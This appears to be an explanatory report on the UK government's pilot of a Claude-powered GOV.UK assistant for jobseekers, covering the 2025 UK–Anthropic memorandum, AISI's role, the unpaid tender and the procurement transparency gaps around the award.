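# The GOV.UK AI assistant for jobseekers that the UK government chose Anthropic to build

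## What was announced in January 2026 and who is involved

The GOV.UK AI assistant is a tool the UK government is developing to help people look for work. It is meant for GOV.UK, the central government's single website and app for information and services. On 27 January 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then the ministry in charge of digital government, announced that the American company Anthropic would help build and pilot the assistant. It uses Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models.

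The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) announced the assistant in a press release titled *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services*. Most of the release is about $1 million from Meta for a group of AI specialists to spend a year building tools for public services. The Anthropic project is covered in a bullet point at the top, two brief paragraphs in the middle and a quotation from an Anthropic executive. DSIT described an assistant that would support people through "crucial life moments", starting with jobseekers, who would get career advice and "help to lock down a job". Use would be "entirely optional", and DSIT expected a pilot to begin later in the year. DSIT gave no price or public launch date, and did not mention Claude or the government team that would share the work.

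In its own post about the project, Anthropic added that Claude would power the assistant and that the company's engineers would work alongside civil servants at the Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs GOV.UK. The stated goal was for the government to be able to maintain the system independently. The assistant would also remember context between visits, and users could control what it remembers and opt out at any time. This is slightly different from DSIT's promise that the assistant is "entirely optional", which means that nobody has to start using it. Anthropic and DSIT both said that the assistant would serve jobseekers first, that nobody would have to use it, and that a pilot would come before any wider release.

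The point readers most often miss is that the assistant still had to be built and piloted. *UK Government brings further AI capability into public services* (Nuthi, 2026), a note for the trade body techUK, described the day's measures, which also included the Meta specialists, as focused on "practical deployment rather than experimentation". For the assistant, the reverse was true. DSIT planned to "build and pilot" it, and Anthropic wrote of testing and iterating "before wider rollout". Some of the trade press made this clear. *DSIT collaborates with Meta and Anthropic to modernise government services* (Dunton, 2026) reported a tool to build and pilot, and PublicTechnology also reported that pilots were still to come.

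Seven weeks after the announcement, the government was still testing the assistant and had no finding yet on whether it was accurate or useful. On 16 March 2026, Ian Murray, the minister for digital government, answered a parliamentary question about it. He wrote that GDS was running the pilot, that it would conclude soon, and that the government would then "evaluate the concept" (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026, a copy of the official record). The purpose at that stage was to learn what value the technology might have for citizens.

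### The organisations

GOV.UK dates from 2012 and holds some 80,000 pages of guidance, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). The GOV.UK app came out in July 2025 and had 563,000 registered users by May 2026, according to Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026). That is roughly one UK adult in a hundred. The tender notice for the assistant, DSIT's *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion* (2025), specified a tool that works with the app, so for now the app's audience limits how many people the assistant could reach.

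GDS has changed ministries twice in two years. It moved from the Cabinet Office to DSIT in July 2024. In July 2026, a new prime minister abolished DSIT and moved GDS to an enlarged Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, as the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* sets out. Responsibility for AI adoption across the public sector went to the Cabinet Office, so the team working on the assistant and the officials in charge of public-sector AI now answer to different departments. The effect on the project is hard to judge, but a Commons committee found that the earlier move caused "operational delays", as its chair Chi Onwurah pointed out in Civil Service World's *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*. Computer Weekly's opinion piece *The departmental deckchairs have been shuffled* raises the concern that GDS will find it harder to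 set standards for other departments from outside the centre of government.

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is the ministry that most jobseekers deal with. It pays working-age benefits and runs the Jobcentres, where staff called work coaches help claimants look for work. In UK Parliament's *Unemployment* (2026), the DWP minister Andrew Western told an MP that workers who lose their jobs to AI would get help from work coaches to find new employment. DWP is also planning its own jobs and careers service and considered AI tools for it, according to the minister Diana Johnson's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Employment Schemes* (2026). Yet neither DSIT nor Anthropic mentioned DWP in January, a conspicuous omission for a tool whose first users are jobseekers.

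Anthropic, which sells AI models, describes itself on its *Partnerships* page as "an AI safety and research company". Its formal relationship with the UK government began with the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), a voluntary, non-binding agreement to explore how AI could improve citizens' access to government information and services.

The other government body connected to the project is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities and weaknesses. The government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, at about the time of the memorandum, according to ITPro's *UK government signs up Anthropic to improve public services*. By January 2026 it had more than 100 researchers, had tested 30 models and had £240 million in funding, according to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action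 Plan: One Year On* (2026). Neither partner stated a role for AISI in building the assistant, but Anthropic wrote that the safeguards it develops with AISI inform how public bodies use Claude. AISI also helped GDS with safety checks on an earlier tool, GOV.UK Chat.

### Chatbots and agents

Claude is a large language model. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, defines large language models as statistical models that developers train on vast amounts of language, and counts them among the technologies behind generative AI. Such a model takes in text, such as a question, and produces text in reply. The software around it determines what else it can do.

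GOV.UK Chat is a fairly simple system. A user types a question into the app, the system searches published GOV.UK guidance for an answer, and the model writes a reply with links to its source pages. The UK government's *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) explains that Chat runs on the same language model as Anthropic's own chatbot. Chat can use earlier messages in a conversation to answer a follow-up question, but it doesn't book or submit anything.

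An agentic system connects the same kind of model to tools, such as databases, a memory or other computer systems. The UK government's *AI Insights* guidance uses an online shop to explain how this works. In ordinary software, a programmer fixes the sequence in advance: create the order, add the items, take the payment, send the goods. In an agentic system, the programmer supplies a set of functions, each with a plain-language description of what it does and what information it needs. The model selects a function based on the goal and these descriptions, and the result of one step can feed into the next. If an item is out of stock, the system might compare prices elsewhere or place a back-order, even though nobody specified that exact sequence in advance.

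Suppose someone has lost a warehouse job and wants to retrain as an electrician. A question-answering chatbot would find the guidance on training and summarise it. An agent with the right connections could look for courses nearby, take account of the working hours the person mentioned last week, draft an application and ask for approval before sending it. (The example is hypothetical.)

This flexibility has drawbacks. The model picks its functions from their descriptions, so a badly worded description can lead it to pick the wrong one. The guidance gives the example of a pricing tool labelled as a weather forecast. The model may also take different steps from one run to the next, which makes the system harder to test than a fixed sequence. The guidance also warns against putting a working prototype straight into public use, because prototypes have rarely had the testing a live service needs,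 which is a good practical reason to run a pilot first.

The ICO notes that "agentic" is a matter of degree, so the term alone doesn't tell us how much the assistant will do. The UK government's *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home*, which announced DSIT's tender in August 2025, described agents that fill in forms, complete applications and book appointments. In January 2026, Anthropic listed more modest functions, including advice, help with access to training, explanations of available support and directing people to the right service. Anthropic also promised that the assistant would actively guide users through government processes, which could mean anything from providing a checklist to completing a form.

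The assistant is separate from GOV.UK Chat, the government's existing chatbot, but the project's changing names have made the two easy to confuse. DSIT's *National AI Tender for frontier AI companies* (2025), a March 2025 notice, called the idea "agentic AI powered GOV.UK Chat", as though it were an upgrade to the chatbot. By August the name was GOV.UK Companion. The Government Digital Service (GDS) has since distinguished between the two. Its *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports on Chat and describes experiments with agentic AI as work "alongside" it. Chat opened to all users of the GOV.UK app in 2026, but this was not the launch of the assistant. In August 2026, GDS's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) still described Chat as a tool for quick answers "based exclusively on GOV.UK guidance".

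### Scan, Pilot, Scale

Both the tender and Anthropic's post describe the assistant as part of a method called Scan, Pilot, Scale. The method comes from the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a set of 50 recommendations by the technology entrepreneur Matt Clifford, which the UK government published on 13 January 2025. SCL, a society for technology lawyers, reported that the government adopted the method for public services in its response to the plan.

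In the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, Clifford complained that successful uses of AI in the public sector tended to stay small and isolated. Under his method, a department first scans, working out what current AI can do and which of its problems that might solve, partly by talking to suppliers. It then pilots by quickly building a prototype or buying one through a light procedure, evaluating it robustly and publishing the results. Spending and paperwork stay small at this stage, and the paperwork grows only as the investment does. A successful pilot can then scale beyond the organisation that tried it, with central funding.

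DSIT counted its talks with AI suppliers and some user research on personalised guides as the assistant's Scan stage. The Pilot would test whether an agentic system was valuable, feasible and deliverable, at first for people aged 16 to 34 who were choosing education, apprenticeships or careers. Scale would follow only if the idea passed a series of "go/no-go gates", points at which the department could stop. By August 2025 the focus had shifted to people entering or re-entering the workforce, and DSIT wanted a prototype within six to twelve months. In March 2025 DSIT had intended to scale up in the financial year 2026/27, which ends in March 2027. By August it was planning a national rollout from late 2027 at the earliest, again only if each stage succeeded.

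The name "National AI Tender", which DSIT gave its competition, probably contributes to the misreading of January's news. In Clifford's plan, national tenders belong to the Scale stage. His example is an NHS fund that shared £21 million among twelve imaging networks to speed up the use of AI diagnostic tools across England. DSIT did hope to end with national procurement, but it used the name at the start of the Pilot stage, for a contract with an estimated value of £0. Someone who knew the term from the plan could reasonably have assumed that the government was already buying a proven product for the whole country.

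Clifford described publishing the results as part of the Pilot stage. By that standard, the assistant's pilot is complete only when the public can read how it performed.

### Timeline

- **13 February 2025:** Technology secretary Peter Kyle and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sign the memorandum.
- **25 March 2025:** DSIT publishes a notice inviting AI companies to discuss the project.
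- **18 August 2025:** DSIT opens the tender for GOV.UK Companion.
- **27 January 2026:** DSIT announces that Anthropic will help build and pilot the assistant.
- **16 March 2026:** Ian Murray tells Parliament that the pilot will conclude soon.
- **14 May 2026:** The Government Digital Service officially launches GOV.UK Chat in the app, seven weeks after a quiet release.
- **22 July 2026:** The UK government sets out the break-up of DSIT and the transfer of GDS.

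## The February 2025 memorandum between the UK and Anthropic

Technology secretary Peter Kyle and Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed the memorandum of understanding on 13 February 2025, almost a year before DSIT announced the assistant. A memorandum of understanding is a written statement of what two parties hope to do together. The UK government published the text, which is about 400 words long, the next day. It does not mention jobseekers, AI agents or GOV.UK, but its aims are broad enough to cover the assistant and many other projects.

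### What the memorandum covers

In the opening section, DSIT and Anthropic agreed that AI could change how governments operate and touch "almost all aspects of society". They also agreed to work together on AI's most important opportunities, but everything in the section is too general to check later.

In the next section, which matters most for the assistant, DSIT and Anthropic wrote that they were "collaborating to explore" how advanced AI tools could improve citizens' online access to government information and services. They also wanted to develop good practice for using frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at the time, in the public sector. The government, but not Anthropic, said it would put public needs, privacy and trust first.

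The commitment to "explore" is weak, since a few meetings and an abandoned prototype would fulfil it. But "information and services" is broad. It includes answering questions about benefit rules, which is information, and booking appointments, which is part of a service, so the wording could cover both GOV.UK Chat and the later assistant.

The memorandum does not mention Claude. Anthropic named the model in a post on the day of the signing and listed public bodies that already used it. Swindon Borough Council had a tool that turned complex documents into accessible formats for people with learning disabilities, and the health department in Washington, DC had a bilingual chatbot. As Anthropic described them, these tools explained or rewrote information but did not fill in forms or make bookings, so they were closer to Chat than to an agent.

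Under the same section, DSIT and Anthropic would "continue" to study the capabilities and security risks of AI systems through AISI, and would work together to reduce those risks.

The memorandum then lists areas for possible later work. In science, Anthropic would contribute its models, and the UK its researchers and data. The two sides also hoped to secure the supply chain for advanced AI, which they did not define, and to get Anthropic's tools to British startups and universities, which are potential customers. The last area is the Anthropic Economic Index, a research project that the company had launched that week. Anthropic analyses anonymised conversations with Claude to estimate how people use AI in different kinds of work, and DSIT wanted to use the figures to inform its policies. This research is the closest the memorandum comes to employment, and it does not include a service for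 jobseekers.

### Legal force

The memorandum's last two sentences set out its legal terms. It is "voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to any binding agreements", so it does not change any contract between the parties. It also "does not prejudice against future procurement decisions", which means DSIT stayed free to buy from Anthropic, a competitor or nobody.

DSIT therefore promised Anthropic no money, contract or data, and Anthropic promised no product, staff or price. The memorandum has no deadline or end date, and either side could have dropped the collaboration at any time without owing the other anything. Doing so would have risked some embarrassment, since both had said publicly that they would work on online services together.

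Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, has described other memoranda in similar terms. In an answer in Parallel Parliament's *Trade Agreements* (2026), he called a technology deal with the United States a "political and policy-level understanding" with no binding obligations. In Parallel Parliament's *OpenAI* (2025), he told an MP that the UK's memorandum with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gave the company no access to public data and did not commit the government to any spending.

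Progress is hard to judge without targets. In July 2025 an MP asked what DSIT had done with Anthropic since February. The minister Feryal Clark replied, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that the department had "continued to deepen its collaboration". Clark named no project, although DSIT had published its first notice about the assistant in March. In March 2026 an MP asked Narayan whether DSIT had agreed specific, measurable deliverables with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Narayan listed none in his answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and referred the MP to the published memoranda.

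The research with AISI shows how little the memorandum binds Anthropic. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a model restricted to approved partners, without first giving it to AISI. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the first time AISI had not taken part in testing an Anthropic model before release, although similar American organisations did get access. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports fears in the UK that only the US government would get to review frontier AI. Later that month it emerged that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until US officials had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

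Anthropic did not break the memorandum by doing this, because it and DSIT had agreed to continue their research and the text does not mention pre-release access. DSIT could not have enforced a promise of access even if the text had included one. On 12 October the UK government announced that AISI would keep its early access. Narayan was "very confident" of testing the latest models but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). On 3 December the Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore told an MP that AISI had strong relationships with developers, including Anthropic, and was still testing leading models before deployment (UK Parliament, 2026, *USA*).

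### A new name for AISI on the same day

*Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the press release that announced the memorandum, was mainly about Kyle's decision to replace "Safety" with "Security" in AISI's name. AISI would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and serious crime, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Further down, the government presented the agreement with Anthropic as the work of a new Sovereign AI unit and promised to seek similar agreements with other leading AI companies. Officials had evidently prepared the two announcements together, because the memorandum already used AISI's new name a day before Kyle made it public.

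Much of the press treated the two announcements as one story about a government that had become keener on AI and less worried about it. Meyer's *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (2025) linked AISI's new remit to a wider effort to align with the Trump administration. Both countries had just refused to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* described a shift towards innovation unhampered by regulation. Sifted's *UK drops safety in AI Security Institute rebrand* also covered both announcements, and described the aim of the Anthropic partnership as cutting costs and making public services more efficient.

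The memorandum only partly supports this reading, though the press release makes it understandable. Research on security risks is one of the memorandum's main elements, and Kyle insisted that AISI's work would not change. In *Letter AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), he told the Commons science and technology committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks. But Meyer pointed out that AISI had previously studied social harms and invited grant applications on them.

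That change has some bearing on a careers tool, which could do harm without threatening national security if, for example, it steered women or older people towards worse-paid jobs. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, told Meyer that the government no longer seemed to treat bias and discrimination as a priority. Meyer asked the government who would now monitor AI bias but had received no reply by publication.

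### Standard clauses and particular ones

DSIT reused much of the memorandum's wording. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) ends with exactly the same two sentences on legal force. Anthropic has also made similar agreements abroad. The memorandum it signed with the Australian Government (2026) on 1 April 2026 covers several of the same subjects but has fuller legal terms.

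| | UK and Anthropic, February 2025 | UK and OpenAI, July 2025 | Australia and Anthropic, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public services | Citizens' access to government information and services online | Help for civil servants, small businesses and citizens; possible work in justice, defence and education | Support for the public service's own AI plan |
| Safety research | Continued research with AISI | Possible expansion of work with AISI, including a new information-sharing programme | Technical exchanges with Australia's AI Safety Institute |
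| Infrastructure | Securing the AI supply chain | Possible role in AI Growth Zones | Forecasts of infrastructure needs; Anthropic to follow national expectations for data centres |
| Economic Index | Yes | No | Yes, with a focus on four industries |
| Legal force | Voluntary and not binding | Same wording | No legal effect |
| Procurement | Future decisions unaffected | Same wording | No preferential treatment in procurement, grants or regulation |

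All three documents praise AI's potential, include research with a national safety institute and support for startups, and state that they are not legally binding. These shared clauses reveal little about what DSIT wanted from Anthropic in particular. *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* (Koh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's October 2026 memorandum with Singapore also covers safety work, including technical exchanges to evaluate the company's models. The Economic Index is Anthropic's own project, so it appears only in Anthropic's agreements.

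The UK's agreement with Anthropic is distinctive for its narrow focus on online public services. OpenAI's memorandum also covers helping citizens navigate public services, but as one item in a much longer list. Australia concentrated on how its public servants could adopt AI.

Even so, these texts did not indicate which company would build the assistant. Anthropic's memorandum does not mention GDS, whereas the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025) says that Cohere, a Canadian AI company, might work with GDS to develop and pilot AI tools across departments.

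DSIT's drafting became more careful. The UK government's December *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) lasts 36 months and creates no financial commitments. The parties need a separate agreement to process personal data between them. Taking part will "neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company in any competition, and neither side intends to do anything that would create a conflict of interest in later procurement. Anthropic's memorandum has none of these terms, which would have been useful because DSIT opened a competition for the assistant six months after signing it.

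### The objection about early access

A company can benefit from a non-binding memorandum. While it explores ideas with a department, it meets the officials, learns which problems worry them and can suggest solutions that suit its own product. A competitor that first hears of the project from a tender notice starts at a clear disadvantage. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* suggested that a show of early collaboration could win OpenAI "a sweeter deal down the road", but acknowledged that the UK could still accept an offer from Anthropic instead.

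Other critics objected that outsiders could not tell what the government had agreed to. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, called OpenAI's memorandum "very thin on detail", according to Computing's *MPs want to see what's behind the curtain in government's OpenAI deal*. The campaign group Foxglove called it "hopelessly vague", according to the BBC's *OpenAI and UK sign deal to use AI in public services*. Anthropic's memorandum is even shorter than OpenAI's. Tech Policy Press' *UK deepens dependence on US tech with new OpenAI partnership* described both as part of a growing list of arrangements with American technology companies.

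The government responds that these agreements are voluntary and that it makes them with many firms. In March 2026 Narayan listed memoranda with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA, Cohere and Anthropic, as Parallel Parliament records. A sixth, the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and ElevenLabs on AI opportunities* (2026), followed in June. The MP had asked how many of the agreements were with companies headquartered in the UK. Narayan gave no number, but replied that all five companies he had listed had "significant office presence or headquarters" in the country. He also pointed to a DSIT commercial strategy that is supposed to help smaller British firms compete, but did not explain how such a firm might get a memorandum.

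There is some evidence that a memorandum achieves little by itself. More than seven months after OpenAI signed its memorandum with the UK, DSIT had run no trials under it, according to a freedom of information reply reported in UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026). But the reply covered only DSIT, and Narayan told Parliament that month that OpenAI was working with the Ministry of Justice.

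Anthropic's case looks different because a project did follow its memorandum. DSIT published its first notice about an agentic tool for GOV.UK 40 days after the signing. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic influenced the idea, and DSIT invited other AI companies to discuss it too. But when Narayan answered the question about deliverables under the memoranda, his example of work with Anthropic was the GOV.UK assistant. He was crediting the memorandum with a project that DSIT had put out to competition, which is awkward if the memorandum really had no bearing on procurement. Records of what DSIT and Anthropic discussed before the tender opened in August 2025 would show whether the company learned anything that its competitors did not.

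## How Anthropic was selected and on what terms

DSIT held a competition for the assistant in August and September 2025 and named Anthropic as its choice in January 2026. It offered no payment for the work. The number of bidders, DSIT's reasons for choosing Anthropic and their signed agreement are not public, so most of the known terms come from documents DSIT wrote before it had a supplier.

### From the first notice to the announcement

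DSIT began by publishing a preliminary market engagement notice on 25 March 2025. Public bodies use these notices to tell companies what they may want and to hear from them before settling the terms. Companies had six days to register for a 30-minute webinar, and each could send at most two people. DSIT did not commit to holding a competition afterwards and would not pay anyone's costs for taking part.

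DSIT described the exercise as one of the first National AI Tenders. According to *The use of AI in public procurement*, a guide by the law firm Shoosmiths, Clifford had wanted such tenders to spread AI quickly across decentralised systems under "mission delivery boards". In this case, however, one department wanted a prototype for a single website.

On Saturday 16 August the UK government publicly asked frontier AI labs to lend specialists for six to twelve months. The specialists would join government AI experts in a "hybrid team" and build a prototype. DSIT opened the tender late on Monday 18 August, took questions until 4 September and closed it at noon on 12 September. Bidders had less than four weeks, although anyone who had attended the webinar in March knew roughly what to expect.

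DSIT expected the contract to start on 1 October, which left 19 days to judge the bids and sign an agreement. It is unclear whether the contract started on time. The UK government announced on 27 January 2026, almost four months after the planned start, that the partnership with Anthropic "launches today". But by mid-March the minister Ian Murray told Parliament that the pilot would conclude soon, which would have been very quick if work had begun only seven weeks earlier. Either Anthropic started before the announcement, or Murray meant a short trial within a longer project.

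The plan also changed between the spring and the summer:

| | March 2025 notice | August 2025 call and tender |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated value | £0 | £0 |
| Contract dates | 16 May 2025 to 15 May 2026 | 1 October 2025 to 1 October 2026, with a possible extension to 1 April 2027 |
| Procedure | Competitive flexible procedure | Open competition below the legal threshold |
| Companies sought | Developers of AI agents with their own language models | "Frontier AI labs" in the public call; "suitable organisations" in the tender |
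| First users | People aged 16 to 34 choosing education, apprenticeships or careers | People entering or re-entering the workforce |
| National rollout | 2026/27, if the pilot succeeded | Late 2027 at the earliest, if each stage succeeded |

The change of procedure left outsiders knowing less about how DSIT would choose. Under a competitive flexible procedure, a buyer designs its own stages and can ask shortlisted companies to demonstrate working prototypes before it chooses a supplier. In the August notice, DSIT said only that it would decide by technical evaluation. The detailed criteria were in the tender pack, which DSIT did not attach to the public notice. The contract was worth £0, so price is very unlikely to have separated the bidders.

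### Who could compete

In March, DSIT wanted companies developing advanced AI agents "with their own bespoke Large Language Models". It said the early engagement was not relevant to AI consultancies or to companies that offered AI digital services, deployment, integration or licensing, unless they were partnered with another bidder. An integrator, for example, takes a model that someone else has trained and connects it to a client's systems.

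DSIT set this restriction because it wanted to find out what the newest models could do, and their developers know them best and can change them. But few companies can afford to train a competitive language model, so the restriction also excluded companies with relevant skills. A small British firm that could have built an excellent careers agent on Claude or one of OpenAI's models would still have needed a partner to enter.

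DSIT marked both notices as particularly suitable for small and medium-sized enterprises and for voluntary, community and social enterprises, although, judging by the published description of the work, very few small organisations could have led a bid. DSIT may have been thinking of the partners a large bidder might bring, or of later contracts.

It is unknown whether the August tender kept the language-model requirement. DSIT referred bidders to its procurement portal for the conditions of participation. The public call for frontier labs and the advice that the industry received suggest that DSIT still had the same companies in mind. In *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion Procurement* (2025), the trade body techUK presented the tender to large technology companies as a chance to lead the government's use of AI. It told smaller firms to look to the paid contracts that might follow, and acknowledged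 that the pro-bono terms were "limiting participation".

Anthropic had a further advantage because GDS already knew its model. In an answer on 30 October 2025, Baroness Lloyd, a government whip in the House of Lords, said GDS was evaluating Claude for the separate GOV.UK Chat after testing OpenAI's models in earlier versions (Parallel Parliament, *Electronic Government*, 2025). OpenAI could have claimed similar familiarity, so this may not have helped Anthropic much against OpenAI, but it would have helped more against a company that had never worked with GDS.

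Lloyd also said that GDS chose models for Chat based on performance, security, data protection, cost and alignment with government standards. There is no comparable public explanation for the assistant, and no public list of companies that Anthropic may have beaten.

### What each side was to provide

techUK described the arrangement as a 12-month pro-bono pilot, meaning that the supplier would work for free. Anthropic's contribution included engineers who would work beside GDS staff. Neither side has said how many there were, or whether they worked on the project full-time.

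It is also unclear who paid for the use of Claude itself. AI companies usually charge by the amount of text a model reads and writes, and an agent that takes many steps can use a lot. Anthropic may have included this usage in the free pilot. If it didn't, the cost could be hard to trace, because departments generally get Anthropic's models through large cloud companies and the bill might appear under one of those companies' names.

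The government was to keep ownership of the product. That could cover the software around the model, the connections to GOV.UK, the instructions that GDS and Anthropic wrote for Claude, and their test results. It is unlikely to include Claude itself, which Anthropic sells to customers worldwide. The signed agreement should specify which parts the government owns and whether Anthropic may reuse what it learned. Both terms would be important if GDS wanted to change suppliers.

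DSIT could also cancel a poor prototype before the end of the pilot, because it had planned go/no-go gates within each stage as well as between them. techUK described the pilot as having a "clear pathway to production deployment". That path existed on paper, but DSIT had not promised to follow it.

### Paid work around the free pilot

Anthropic is unpaid, but the trade body techUK told its members that DSIT would probably run paid procurements as the pilot developed, subject to approval. Its examples included security, accessibility, data engineering, and evaluation and testing frameworks. techUK's *AI in the public sector from exemplars to everyday agents* advised companies interested in future stages to register through two existing government purchasing agreements for AI.

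A £99,000 contract shows what this paid work could look like. DSIT (2026) awarded it to Mthree Corporate Consulting on 26 January 2026, the day before the Anthropic announcement, for cloud engineering and technical delivery on the "GOV.UK Agents initiative". The contract ran from 27 January to 31 March, at about £11,000 a week. DSIT awarded it under a framework, which is an agreement with pre-approved suppliers.

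DSIT did not mention Anthropic or the assistant in the Mthree notice. A connection is very likely because the initiative was called "GOV.UK Agents" and GDS was running the pilot during the same weeks, but the initiative could have included other experiments. The £99,000 is one known payment for related work, not the total cost of the assistant, which includes civil servants' salaries and is not public.

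Mthree is not a small or medium-sized enterprise, according to the same notice. One contract is too little evidence to judge the promise of paid opportunities for smaller firms, but this one does not support it.

### The missing award notice

In March 2026, seven weeks after the announcement, DSIT's procurement record for the assistant contained only the two notices from 2025. It had no award notice and did not name Anthropic.

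The contract's low value probably explains this, although it looks suspicious. The Procurement Act 2023, which governs most public purchasing in the UK, applies its full rules only to contracts above certain values. Good Law Project's *Public bodies hand out AI deals for £500m without competition* (2026), an article by a campaign group, gives thresholds ranging from £207,720 for bodies such as local councils to £5,193,000 for defence and security works. Lighter rules apply to smaller contracts, and the smallest require no notices.

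The UK government (2026) puts that lower limit at £12,000 including VAT for central government. According to *Below threshold contracts*, a guide from the purchasing consortium LUPC, a department awarding a contract worth at least that much must normally publish a tender notice before advertising the contract elsewhere, and must publish the contract's details as soon as possible after signing. Murray gave MPs the same limit in a March 2026 answer in Parallel Parliament, and added that the published details include the winning supplier.

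The assistant had an estimated value of £0, below the £12,000 threshold, so DSIT did not have to advertise the tender or publish an award notice. It chose to advertise, presumably because it wanted bids, but apparently chose not to publish the outcome in the same place. It is a little absurd that anyone can look up the dates, supplier and price of Mthree's nine-week contract, while there is no such record of the more important agreement with Anthropic.

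DSIT could have voluntarily published more. It issued a contract award notice for its *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme*, a scheme of up to eight identical research and development contracts, even though those contracts were exempt from the Procurement Act. A similar notice for the assistant would have taken almost no effort and would have given the supplier, the start date and perhaps the number of bids.

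People have reported a commercial win despite the lack of a notice. Blockchain News' *Anthropic Wins UK Government Contract for AI-Powered GOV.UK Assistant* said that the company had "secured a contract" and that the deal turned the 2025 memorandum into "an active deployment". There may well be a signed contract, since DSIT advertised one, but there is no public evidence that it has a price. The government had not deployed anything to the public, and the memorandum did not lead directly to the deal, because DSIT held an open competition in between.

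Anthropic's post says that DSIT had "selected" the company and presents the assistant as one of the first major outcomes of their work since the memorandum. Neither Anthropic nor DSIT mentioned a tender, so readers could easily assume there was no competition. PublicTechnology's *Government brings in Anthropic and Meta to support service transformation* (2026) used the more careful word "engagement" and gave no contract value. In short, DSIT selected Anthropic for an unpaid pilot after a competition whose details it has not published.

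### The case for an unpaid pilot

In 2025 nobody knew whether an AI agent could reliably guide people through public services. Buying a national system would have been risky, and even a conventional paid pilot would have required DSIT to price something it didn't yet understand. A free pilot let it test a prototype while risking little more than staff time and some contractors' fees.

The government now recommends "pro-bono pilot competitions" to other public bodies as a way to explore unproven technology, and uses the assistant as its example. Several companies are supposed to build prototypes at the same time, for a year or more, with no promise of paid work. If the technology is shown to work, the government then holds a separate competition for a paid contract.

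Much of the value of this approach comes from having several companies take part, but that seems to be missing here. DSIT's tender invited "suitable organisations", in the plural, but Anthropic is the only company it named in January. If there was no second prototype, GDS could learn whether Claude was good enough but not how it compared with other models. If the assistant gave poor advice about apprenticeships, GDS would struggle to tell whether AI agents in general were unready for the job or whether another company's model would have done better. It also wouldn't know whether a cheaper model could do the same work.

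### What an unpaid supplier gains

Anthropic could benefit without being paid in cash, because a national government is an impressive first customer. Anthropic's Pip White said that the partnership was "setting the standard" for how governments bring AI into their services. techUK had likewise told bidders that the winner could establish a template for public services around the world.

In *100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*, the UK government said its Sovereign AI unit would become an early customer of the winning firms. It expected this to help them sell more widely, since they could point to a buyer already using their product. The same reasoning applies to Anthropic, though it needed the help far less.

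A company with a dozen employees can't easily lend engineers to the government for a year in return for a good reference, while Anthropic can treat the cost as research or marketing. So the £0 price, which looks like a saving for taxpayers, also decided much of the competition before anyone submitted a bid. This matters more because DSIT planned the pilot as the first stage of a national service.

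By the time a paid competition opens, Anthropic should know where GOV.UK's systems cause trouble and which requests confuse the assistant, and GDS staff will have spent months learning to work with Claude. A competitor would have to guess at much of what Anthropic had learned and charge for the risk. Officials could in good faith prefer the company that had already shown them a working product.

The law provides some protection. Local Government Lawyer explains that if a change pushes a small contract over the legal threshold, making it a "convertible" contract, the public body must follow the rules for changing large contracts and publish a notice. DSIT's successor therefore could not quietly enlarge the £0 agreement into one worth millions. For a new contract above the threshold, the UK government also tells public bodies to "have regard to" value for money, sharing information that helps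 suppliers understand their decisions, and removing or reducing barriers for small firms. This duty is fairly weak, because officials must give each objective genuine thought but can still decide that something else matters more.

Under all of these rules, Anthropic keeps what it learned during the pilot. The best remedy would be to give every bidder in a paid competition the pilot's test results and technical documentation, which government ownership of the product should make possible.

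The price of the next stage is also uncertain, and Anthropic's dealings with the US government show how quickly an introductory offer can change. American federal agencies could use Claude for $1 per user until 31 October 2026 (Will (2026), in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*). Days before that offer ended, the agency that negotiates federal purchases announced a 40% discount on charges for the amount of text processed, with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). The discount may be good value, but an agency's bill now grows with use, and nobody could have predicted it from the $1 price. Similarly, the UK cannot predict the cost of a national service from a free pilot, and it would need to know that cost before committing itself.

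### The government's reply

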